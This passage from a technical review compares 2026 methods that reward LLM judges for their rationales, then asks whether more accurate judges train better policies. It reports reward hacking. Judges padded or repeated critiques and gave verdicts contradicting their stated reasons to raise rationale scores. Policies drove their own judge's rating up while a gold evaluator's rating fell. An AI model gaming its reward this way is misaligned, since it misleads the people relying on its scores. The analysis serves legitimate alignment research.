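Four methods published in 2026 train a judge on its rationale as well as its verdict. RM-NLHF (Wang, Wang and colleagues) and RationaleRM (Wang, Liu and colleagues) compare the rationale with reasons that human annotators wrote. R-Align (Lai and colleagues) compares it with a reference rationale from a stronger model. DeCert, introduced in *Judging the Justification*, uses no reference and checks the judge's claims against the two answers. None of the four ranks a judgment with the wrong verdict above one with the right verdict, so they differ mainly in how they treat correct verdicts.

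### What a rationale reward changes

Suppose six of eight judgments on the autumn leaves pair pick A, the labelled answer. Three of the six count B's words, and the other three cite A's friendly tone. Let $a$ be the correctness reward, and let $c$ be 1 if the rationale passes some check and 0 if it fails. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Picks A, counts the words | Picks A, cites the tone | Picks B |
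|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $a$ (correctness only) | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| $a(1 + 0.5c)$ | +0.96 | +0.11 | −1.61 |
| $a(1 + c)$ | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| $a \cdot c$ | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

Training still makes the judgments about tone slightly more likely with a small bonus, but slightly less likely with a bonus of 1. Using the product $a \cdot c$ as the reward penalises them as much as a wrong verdict.

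Unlike the correctness reward, a rationale reward also provides a signal when all eight judgments pick A, as long as some rationales pass the check and others fail. But on hard pairs, every rationale in the group can fail. The product then makes every reward 0, so the judge doesn't even learn which verdict was right, as it still would with a bonus.

### Overlap with human critiques

RM-NLHF uses the bonus. A judgment gets a reward of −1 if its format is unreadable, 0 if its verdict is wrong, and $1 + \lambda c$ if its verdict is correct, where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The check measures the F1 overlap between the judge's main arguments and the annotators', and $c$ is 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5.

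Wang, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini to compare the arguments during training because Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than seven times as much per token. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than Gemini on their hand-labelled critiques, so the rationale reward is noisier than their measurements of flawed critiques.

Most preference datasets contain no written critiques, so the simplest solution is to add the bonus on HelpSteer3 pairs, which have them, and reward correctness alone on the rest. When Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this, the judge did worse than one rewarded only for correctness on every pair. They blame conflicting reward signals. A likely cause is that the judge was learning to find the annotators' reasons on some pairs and to use whatever predicted the label on others. The larger rewards on HelpSteer3 pairs are probably not the cause, because GRPO standardises the rewards for each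 pair separately.

Their solution is a second, scalar model, MetaRM, which reads the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward the judgment would have earned if the pair had a human critique. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs by minimising the squared error of its predictions. On a pair without a human critique, a correct verdict earns either 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is larger, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

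The judge's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM trained only on the early ones gradually becomes less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore update it at every step. After the judge writes new judgments, MetaRM trains on those from HelpSteer3 pairs and then scores the rest. The updated MetaRM stayed accurate and produced better judges than one that stopped learning before GRPO began. It also did about as well as using human critiques on every pair, although the researchers warn that this may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of data.

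### The order of the reasons

RationaleRM has the judge list its reasons from most to least important, and the reward depends on the order as well as the content. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matches the judge's reasons one-to-one with the annotators' points. The score is average precision, a measure from research on search engines. If the annotators made $n$ points, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P(k)\,m_k$$

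where $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is $a \times \text{AP}$.

Say the annotators gave four reasons and the judge lists five. If its first, third and fourth reasons match, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.60$$

If it opens with two irrelevant remarks, so that the matches come third, fourth and fifth, then

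$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{5}\right) = 0.36$$

The two lists contain the same three matching reasons, so they get the same F1 score. Average precision gives a higher score to the judge that puts the important reasons first. It also varies more smoothly than a pass-or-fail score, so GRPO can often rank several partly successful rationales within a group.

A correct verdict gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one, if none of its reasons match those the annotators wrote down. This penalises empty praise, but it also penalises valid objections that the annotators didn't record. Even if several judgments raise the same valid objection, each gets 0 unless one of its other reasons matches.

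### Passing both checks

R-Align's reward is the product $a \cdot c$, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for every training pair, in the same way as for the test pairs. A judge's rationale passes if it includes the decisive factors in the reference.

Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, so the advantages in the table don't apply exactly, but a verdict that is correct by luck still gets the same reward as a wrong one.

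Having Gemini 3 Pro check every judgment during training would have been too expensive, so Lai and colleagues compared four open models as substitutes. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, whose decisions agreed most closely with Gemini 3 Pro's (F1 of 0.91 on RewardBench 2 and 0.84 on HelpSteer3). The much smaller Qwen3-14B scored 0.89 and 0.81, so a cheaper checker would probably work almost as well.

### Checking claims without a reference

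*Judging the Justification* treats a rationale as an argument that should justify the verdict by itself. Decision-Certificate Supervision (DeCert) scores this argument in three ways. Each judgment compares the answers on a fixed set of criteria. For general requests, the weights are 30% correctness, 30% following instructions, 25% completeness and 15% clarity.

**Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A model checks each claim against the answers, and a conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it relies on. Soundness is $\prod_k s_k^{\omega_k}$, where $s_k$ is the lowest claim score on criterion $k$ and $\omega_k$ is the criterion's weight. A single claim with a score of 0 therefore makes soundness 0.

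**Coverage** is about whether the rationale mentions what matters. GPT-4o-mini reads the request and both answers, without seeing any judgment, and lists up to six important issues. Each issue $t$ has an importance $\rho_t$ between 1 and 3. Coverage is

$$S_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\sum_t \rho_t\, m_t\, q_t}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

where $m_t$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well one of the judge's claims addresses the issue, and $q_t$ is the soundness of that claim.

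**Decision support** is about whether the verdict follows. The comparison on criterion $k$ has a value $d_k$ between −1 (B is better) and +1 (A is better). If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, its value could be anything in that range, and the score assumes the worst case for the verdict:

$$S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $v$ is +1 for a verdict of A and −1 for a verdict of B.

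Suppose a rationale on the autumn leaves pair correctly says that B breaks the word limit, that both answers are accurate and that A is clearer. It doesn't mention completeness. The worst case is 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.20, so decision support is 0.60. If the issue list contains the word limit with importance 3 and B's fuller explanation with importance 1, coverage is 0.75. All the claims are true, so soundness is 1. The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores:

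$$Q = (1 \times 0.75 \times 0.60)^{1/3} = 0.77$$

A rationale that mentions only A's friendly tone has a coverage of 0, so its overall quality is 0 too.

The formula can undervalue a short argument. If the only reason given in a rationale is that B has 29 words and the limit is 15, three of the four criteria are left undecided. The worst case is then 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and decision support falls to 0.30, even though a reader who takes the limit seriously needs no other reason.

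To turn the scores into training data, the researchers collect eight judgments on each pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and rank the judgments by $(a + 0.5Q)/1.5$. A correct verdict always ranks above a wrong one, because it scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33. If the eight include both kinds of verdict, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked judgments form a DPO pair. If all eight are correct, the judgments with the best and worst rationales form a pair as long as their quality differs by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from these all-correct groups, which ordinary DPO on verdicts can't use.

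One example concerns how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly calculates about 6.62 hours, while answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and arrives at about five minutes. Two judgments pick A, so the correctness reward would be 1 for both. One identifies the conversion error and has a quality of 0.98. The other calls the five-minute result factually correct but prefers A for its presentation, and has a quality of 0.49.

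### Gains over correctness-only training

The cleanest comparisons use the same base model and training pairs and change only the training signal:

| Method and judge | Test | Correctness only | With rationale signal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Average of seven test sets | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| RationaleRM, 14B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| RationaleRM, 30B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 80.3% | 84.6% |
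| R-Align, 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| R-Align, 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align, 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| DeCert, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| DeCert, Qwen3-8B | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 60.9% | 64.1% |

The DeCert averages use position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench, which partly explains why they are so much lower than RationaleRM's.

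RM-NLHF's average accuracy over the seven test sets is 1.9 points higher than that of correctness-only training. Wang, Wang and colleagues give its average as 64.8%, which would be a gain of 3.2 points, but that figure leaves out a set on which the judge scored only 55.2%, while the correctness-only average includes it. Accuracy improved on every set, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on the Reddit stories in LitBench to 3.2 on RewardBench 2. Only the HelpSteer3 pairs had human critiques, so MetaRM seems to have extended some of the critiques' benefit to other kinds of requests, though very little to stories.

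RationaleRM reports the largest gains in accuracy, mostly on JudgeBench. Its 14-billion-parameter judge rose from 70.0% to 79.1% on that test and its 30-billion-parameter judge from 75.7% to 82.0%, or about 32 and 22 more pairs judged correctly out of 350. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Code scores rose on both tests, and Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the judges learned to verify code. On JudgeBench, though, the larger judge's rise from 76.2% to 95.2% on code is only eight more pairs.

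R-Align barely changed accuracy on HelpSteer3, but there was little room for improvement. The correctness-only 14-billion-parameter judge already scored 75.5%, about the same as GPT-5's 76.0%. Its reasons had more room to improve, and R-Align raised the F-Score, the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale, from 40.1% to 54.0%.

DeCert's gains are small enough that chance might explain them. Its Qwen judge gained 2.7 points on RM-Bench and 3.7 on JudgeBench, while two runs of J1 with nearly equivalent rewards differed by 2.6 and 2.9 points on the same tests. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because both of DeCert's base models improved on both tests.

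*Judging the Justification* also reports that DeCert improved position-consistent accuracy without training on both response orders. The largest gain was 14.8 points, for the Llama judge on HelpSteer3, which rose from 45.2% when untrained to 60.0% after training. Supervised fine-tuning on the best judgments, before any DPO, accounts for 8.9 of those points. It is unclear how much a correctness-only judge would have gained on this test. In a better-controlled comparison, adding the pairs with identical verdicts to correctness-only training raised the Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench.

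The comparisons with other developers' judges are less reliable. DeCert's Qwen judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, higher than every open judge the researchers tested. But they measured GRAM-R² at 69.8%, while its developers reported 85.7%. The two groups must have run the test differently, so DeCert's lead may depend on the setup.

### Whether the rationales improved

All four studies examined the rationales themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind a smaller share of correct verdicts with RM-NLHF than with other judges of similar size. For RationaleRM and R-Align, the table compares the same base models before training, after correctness-only training and with a rationale reward:

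| Judge and measure | Untrained | Correctness only | With rationale reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RationaleRM, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| RationaleRM, rationale consistency on creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| R-Align 8B, F-Score on HelpSteer3 | 39.5% | 40.4% | 47.8% |
| R-Align 14B, F-Score on HelpSteer3 | 44.5% | 40.1% | 54.0% |
| R-Align 14B, F-Score on PPE Preference | 41.1% | 35.6% | 48.1% |

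RationaleRM's reward reversed the damage from correctness-only training. Correctness-only training lowers the share of reasons that cite concrete evidence, but with RationaleRM's reward that share ended at 98.7%. One-sided praise fell from 62.0% of reasons to 0.05%. But the judge trained on lists that contain only faults, so almost any judge that learned to match them would stop praising. On creative writing, which a different group of annotators had reviewed, the judge recovered only slightly more of the human reasons than the untrained model did. Most of what it learned was therefore specific to the HelpSteer3 annotators or to the kinds of requests they reviewed.

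R-Align's F-Scores have a similar problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for training and testing, and it also decided which test rationales passed. A judge could raise its F-Score by learning which factors Gemini 3 Pro tends to call decisive. This is less of a worry on HelpSteer3, where the references summarise human reviews, than on PPE Preference, where they justify a vote that came without reasons.

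The evidence for DeCert is stronger in this respect, because the researchers tested it on a measure not used in its training. They used average precision to score the judge's reasons against the human lists from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. The untrained model scored 0.206, DeCert without the same-verdict pairs scored 0.221, and the full method scored 0.262. The gain is modest, but the judge was trained without human reasons.

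*Judging the Justification* also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the rationale changed too. After DeCert, the rationales described the edited answers more accurately. The share that updated their assessment rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for the Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for the Qwen judge. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen. The test covers only how the rationale describes the edited issue, so it can't establish that the issue decided the verdict. The paper acknowledges that its analyses don't show whether the rationales reflect how the judge reached its decision.

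### How judges exploit rationale rewards

A judge can also learn to earn a reward for its reasons without judging better. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried rewarding average precision alone, without multiplying it by the correctness reward. The judge learned to list reasons that matched the human points and then gave verdicts that contradicted them. The reward did not depend on the verdict, so training did not push the judge to make its verdicts agree with its reasons.

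Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a milder version of this, in which the model could receive the bonus for its critique even when its verdict was wrong. It still received a separate reward for a correct verdict. Average accuracy over the seven test sets fell only from 63.4% to 62.8%, but late in training the critiques stopped improving and at times got worse.

They also tried measuring overlap by recall, the share of the annotators' arguments that the judge found. Judges began producing far too many critiques, because adding critiques never lowers recall. Their reward rose during training while their accuracy on the test sets fell. If the annotators' only argument is about the word limit, a judge that lists ten possible complaints about answer B, including that one, has a recall of 100%. An F1 score discourages this because the nine irrelevant complaints bring precision down to 10% and F1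 to 0.18, well below the threshold of 0.5.

Judges could inflate the F1 score too. In long training runs, they began to repeat the same critique many times, and the rationale reward rose while the correctness reward fell. Suppose a judge makes one argument that matches the only human argument and three that don't, for an F1 score of 0.4. If it repeats the matching argument four more times and the grader counts every repetition as a match, precision rises from 1/4 to 5/8 and F1 to 0.77, so the rationale now passes. Wang, Wang and colleagues fixed this by instructing the grader to look for repeated arguments first.

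RationaleRM's one-to-one matching prevents that trick, because a second copy of a reason can't match a human point that is already matched. But average precision has a weaker form of recall's problem, because reasons added at the end of the list never lower the score. In the example that scored 0.60, a sixth reason leaves the score unchanged if it matches nothing and raises it to 0.77 if it matches the fourth human point. A judge therefore has an incentive to keep adding reasons after it has listed the good ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues require lists of a fixed length, such as five reasons, in testing but not in training.

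### Models that check other models

*Judging the Justification* objects to reference rationales because they are expensive and because similarity to a reference doesn't establish that a rationale supports its verdict. A judge could cite the word limit, as the annotator did, but falsely claim that B has 50 words. DeCert's soundness check should catch the error, while a grader that looks only for the same main argument may miss it. DeCert can also credit a valid reason that no annotator listed.

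*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) trains a model to verify mathematical reasoning and uses a second model, called a meta-verifier, to penalise it for reporting defects that aren't there. DeCert also uses one model to check another's criticism. The task is better defined in mathematics, where the validity of a proof step doesn't depend on the reader's taste. DeCert handles requests where someone must also decide which true criticisms matter, and it leaves that decision to GPT-4o-mini and to criteria that a language model helped write.

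The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's issue lists with human annotations on 500 pairs. The model found 29% of the issues the annotators had identified, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs, for an average F1 score of 0.29. The more expensive GPT-4o reached 0.33. These scores are low for a model whose list determines what a good rationale has to mention. Human annotators may not agree much with one another, so some of the extra issues could be valid. But a judge that raises an important issue missing from GPT-4o-mini's list gets no coverage credit for it.

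In another test, the researchers altered 2,000 judgments and checked whether the quality score fell by more than 0.05. It fell that far for 89.5% of judgments with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those missing a key argument. It also did so for 16.5% of judgments when the researchers added a true advantage of the losing answer, and for 20.5% when they added irrelevant but true details. DeCert is therefore much better at detecting fabrications than omissions, and it sometimes penalises a judgment for crediting the losing answer with a real strength.

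The benefit also depends on how the three scores are combined. The Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench was 52.9% with the standard geometric mean, 43.0% with an ordinary average, and 46.7% with correctness-only training. A rationale with perfect soundness and coverage but no support for its verdict scores 0.67 under an ordinary average and 0 under the geometric mean. Surprisingly, this choice matters more than whether the same-verdict pairs are used at all, though repeated runs would show how much of the difference is chance.

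### Costs and assumptions

| Method | Needs before training | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | Human critiques for some pairs | GPT-5-mini where critiques exist, MetaRM elsewhere |
| RationaleRM | Human reasons for every pair, split into points | A 30B model on every judgment |
| R-Align | A reference from Gemini 3 Pro for every pair | GPT-OSS-120B on every judgment |
| DeCert | An issue list for each pair and checks on eight judgments | None |

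Wang, Wang and colleagues found that one training step for the 7-billion-parameter judge took 156 seconds with the correctness reward. With RM-NLHF, it took 196 seconds if the comparison with human critiques ran while the judge was still writing, and 289 seconds if it ran afterwards. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, the faster arrangement raised the time from 655 to 766 seconds. DeCert has the simplest training, because it scores about 96,000 judgments once and then uses ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on four GPUs. But it lacks GRPO's main advantage and never corrects mistakes that the judge starts making later.

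Collecting more human reasons is harder than adding computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that asking annotators to explain their judgments also makes the labels more careful, so the added cost brings some benefit even without a rationale reward. They regard human reasons as necessary for now, since the best models they tested recovered only about 40% of them. RM-NLHF needs fewer human reasons, but it assumes that what MetaRM learns about good critiques from HelpSteer3 applies elsewhere. Wang, Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for groups of readers whose preferences differ from those of the HelpSteer3 annotators.

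R-Align relies on a strong model to explain why the labelled answer won, which works best when there is a clear reason. DeCert relies on models being more reliable at checking small claims than at judging a whole critique. That is plausible for a word count or a unit conversion, but less so for a claim that one message of sympathy sounds warmer than another.

All four methods still give the label priority over the reasons. If an annotator had ignored the fifteen-word limit and labelled B the better answer about autumn leaves, a judge that counted the words and picked A would get no reward under RM-NLHF, RationaleRM or R-Align. DeCert would rank its judgment below every judgment that picked B, even those with false reasons.

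## Whether more accurate judges train better models

Developers often choose a judge by its static accuracy, assuming that one that matches more labels also trains a better policy. Malik and colleagues had already found evidence against this with RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues note that scores on that benchmark tracked how well reward models pick the best of several answers, but often failed to predict how well a policy performed after reinforcement learning. In 2026, four groups trained policies with generative judges and compared the results.

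### How a judge's errors reach the policy

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can differ from its accuracy during training, because the policy's answers change with every update. Suppose a judge always picks the worse answer when that answer is full of technical terms, and is right 85% of the time on all other pairs. If 4% of the test pairs trigger this flaw, the judge's static accuracy is 0.96 × 85%, or 81.6%, so the flaw barely lowers it. During training, however, the judge keeps picking answers full of technical terms, so the policy writes more of them. Once half of the pairs trigger the flaw, the judge is right only 42.5% of the time.

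The comparisons can also become harder. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges on answers from a pool of different models, then had them score eight answers from one policy to the same prompt. Answers from one model usually resemble one another more than answers from different models do.

It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. Raychev and colleagues give a short derivation for a policy that trains with DPO. Let $D$ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better answer over the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the policy. The loss is $-\log \text{sigmoid}(\beta D)$ if the judge picks the better answer and $-\log \text{sigmoid}(-\beta D)$ if it picks the worse one. The difference between the two is

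$$L_{\text{wrong}} - L_{\text{right}} = \log \frac{\text{sigmoid}(\beta D)}{\text{sigmoid}(-\beta D)} = \beta D$$

A wrong verdict therefore changes the gradient by $\beta \nabla D$, and the size of this change depends on the pair, although static accuracy counts every wrong verdict equally. If the two answers are nearly identical, a change in the weights that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, so $\nabla D$ is small and the mistake does little harm. If the answers are very different, a wrong verdict can push the policy a long way in the wrong direction.

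A judge can also affect which pairs the policy learns from. Raychev and colleagues showed each judge the responses in both orders and dropped the pair if its two verdicts disagreed. Two equally accurate judges can contradict themselves on different pairs, so their policies train on different data. The experiment's records are not enough to estimate how much either effect contributed to the results.

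### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy on standard tests, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model and a prompted Qwen3-14B. Their accuracies were 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE Preference. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer from another model. The reward was +1 if the policy's answer won and −1 if it lost or was much longer than the reference.

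The reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also improved on outside benchmarks, but the performance of the policy trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute this to spurious correctness (correct verdicts with unsound rationales), which was much more common in the Reward Reasoning Model. But the two judges also differ in size and training, and position bias could be part of the explanation. The 7-billion-parameter version of the Reward Reasoning Model is very sensitive to response order, and a judge that partly rewards an answer for its position gives the policy less information about quality. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy did not predict the outcome, but it can't show why.

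The same researchers trained policies with six judges based on Qwen3, including those that R-Align had rewarded for sound rationales. Accuracy and F-Score (the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale) are for HelpSteer3. The last two columns average the published benchmark scores separately for tests with checkable answers and tests that language models grade:

| Judge | Accuracy | F-Score | Policy, all eight tests | Five checkable tests | Three model-graded tests |
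|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, correctness only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, correctness only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

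The two trained 8-billion-parameter judges provide the most useful comparison, because their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on any of the three test sets, but the policy trained with the R-Align judge scored 2.1 points higher. This suggests that better rationales can help a policy even when the verdicts are no more accurate on labelled pairs. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge also led, but its lead is harder to interpret because that judge was 3.9 points more accurate on RewardBench 2 than its correctness-only counterpart.

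Training judges only on correctness did little to improve the policies trained with them. At 8 billion parameters, it raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with that judge scored slightly lower than the one trained with the prompted model.

None of the judges raised the average score on the checkable tests, which cover maths, science, code and following precise instructions. Lai and colleagues describe this as a familiar trade-off between general helpfulness and specialised ability. R-Align reduced the loss on these tests but didn't remove it, and every policy's overall improvement came from tests graded by another language model.

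Lai and colleagues also calculated how well a judge's test scores predict the average score of the policy trained with it. On HelpSteer3, the correlation across seven judges was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for F-Score. The low correlation for accuracy depends heavily on one judge, the Reward Reasoning Model. Without it, the scores in the table give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for F-Score. The same recalculation gives 0.66 and 0.81 on RewardBench 2, and 0.65 and 0.92 on PPE Preference. F-Score remains the better predictor on all three sets, but six judges from one model family are too few to establish how much better.

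### A second test of rationale-trained judges

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared two 30-billion-parameter judges, one trained on correctness alone and one also rewarded for matching human reasons. Each trained a policy of the same size for 90 steps with GRPO. The policies began with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning in following instructions. The table gives their scores on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, with confidence intervals in brackets:

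| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% (11.0–13.9) | 41.1% (38.8–43.3) |
| Correctness-only judge | 19.1% (17.5–20.9) | 62.0% (60.3–63.6) |
| Rationale-trained judge | 21.2% (19.6–23.4) | 69.1% (67.5–71.0) |

The intervals for the two judges overlap on hard prompts but are far apart on creative writing. The intervals cover uncertainty in the benchmark score, not differences between training runs, and each judge trained only one policy. On creative writing, reinforcement learning with the correctness-only judge added 21 points and the rationale reward added 7 more, so most of the improvement did not depend on the rationale reward.

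Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative-writing requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit or an element the story must include, that a judge trained only on correctness fails to check. But the judge trained on rationales was also more accurate, averaging 84.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench compared with 80.3% for the correctness-only judge. The result is therefore equally consistent with the usual view that a more accurate judge trains a better policy.

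### Judges that give only a verdict

Raychev and colleagues tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning trains a better policy than one that gives only a one-letter verdict. Their gold evaluator, the model whose preferences count as the truth in an experiment, was the 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from Reddit votes. This model had also labelled the story pairs for their smaller judges. The verdict-only judges learned these labels by supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning judges learned them with GRPO. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judge matched more of the labels than the verdict-only judge.

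The researchers trained the policies with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge picked the better one. Every ten steps, the researchers saved stories from the policy for the gold evaluator to compare.

They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 points to winning 85%. The table shows how far the verdict-only judge's policy was ahead when each policy was at its peak:

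| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead is entirely above zero. As with Arena Hard, the intervals don't include variation between training runs. Individual ratings are also unstable. In a related comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 within ten steps, while another's fell from 577 to 501. Each policy's peak is the highest of roughly 47 such ratings, so it partly reflects luck. If each policy's five best ratings are averaged instead,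 the verdict-only judge still leads in seven of the eight settings, but its average lead falls from 126 points to 107.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge showed a pattern typical of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating under the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501.

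Raychev and colleagues suggest that the correctness reward may teach rationales that lead to the right label on human-written stories but are unreliable on the policy's own stories. They didn't test this. Their judges also differed both in training method and in whether they wrote a rationale. A verdict-only judge trained with GRPO would help to separate the two effects.

### Judge size and the choice of checkpoint

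Larger judges mostly trained better policies. When verdict-only judges trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, the five best ratings averaged 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A judge larger than the policy can therefore still be too small. With reasoning judges, however, the average fell from 1488 with the 8-billion-parameter judge to 1437 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

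Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all the settings to summarise the effect of size. Doubling the size of a verdict-only judge was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the size of its policy with a gain of 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119 respectively. The fit has six coefficients for only 16 results, so it describes these runs but can't reliably predict others.

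The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between the policy and the judge depended on the kind of judge. With verdict-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, while the reverse arrangement scored 1513. With reasoning judges, the arrangement with the larger judge did better (1488 against 1402). Reasoning judges also need much more computation per verdict, even when the total number of parameters is the same.

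Larger policies may also exploit a weak judge sooner. When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge supplied the reward, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training. A developer who tests a judge on a small policy could miss a problem that appears early in a larger one.

The choice of checkpoint, a version of the judge saved during training, also matters. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps and used the saved versions to train policies. The judge's static accuracy rose steadily from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 judge trained a better policy than the more accurate step-300 judge. This was a single comparison and the ratings are unstable, so it doesn't establish that stopping early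 generally helps.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that size alone didn't prevent reward hacking in their experiment. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give a score without reasoning. The gold evaluator's scores eventually fell sharply for every policy, even though most policies were receiving the highest possible score from their own judge. With larger judges, the gold evaluator's scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the decline at any of the four strengths they tried.

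Keeping the policy close to its starting point didn't help the story-writing models either. With a verdict-only judge, Raychev and colleagues loosened this constraint by reducing DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, and the peak rating rose from 357 to 1122.

### Reasoning judges that copied the gold evaluator

On general instructions, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies trained with reasoning judges got much higher scores from the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, than policies trained with score-only judges. The score-only judges learned to reproduce only the evaluator's scores, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning too and were then trained with GRPO.

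The researchers then used the judges to train policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score rather than a whole number. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4. Using expected scores makes it easier to rank eight similar answers.

Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold evaluator and 0 is what chance would produce:

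| Judge | Agreement | How the gold evaluator scored the policies |
|---|---:|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell sharply after an early peak |
| 14B, score only, with criteria from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
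| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.9 | Showed more reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to very high scores |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to very high scores |

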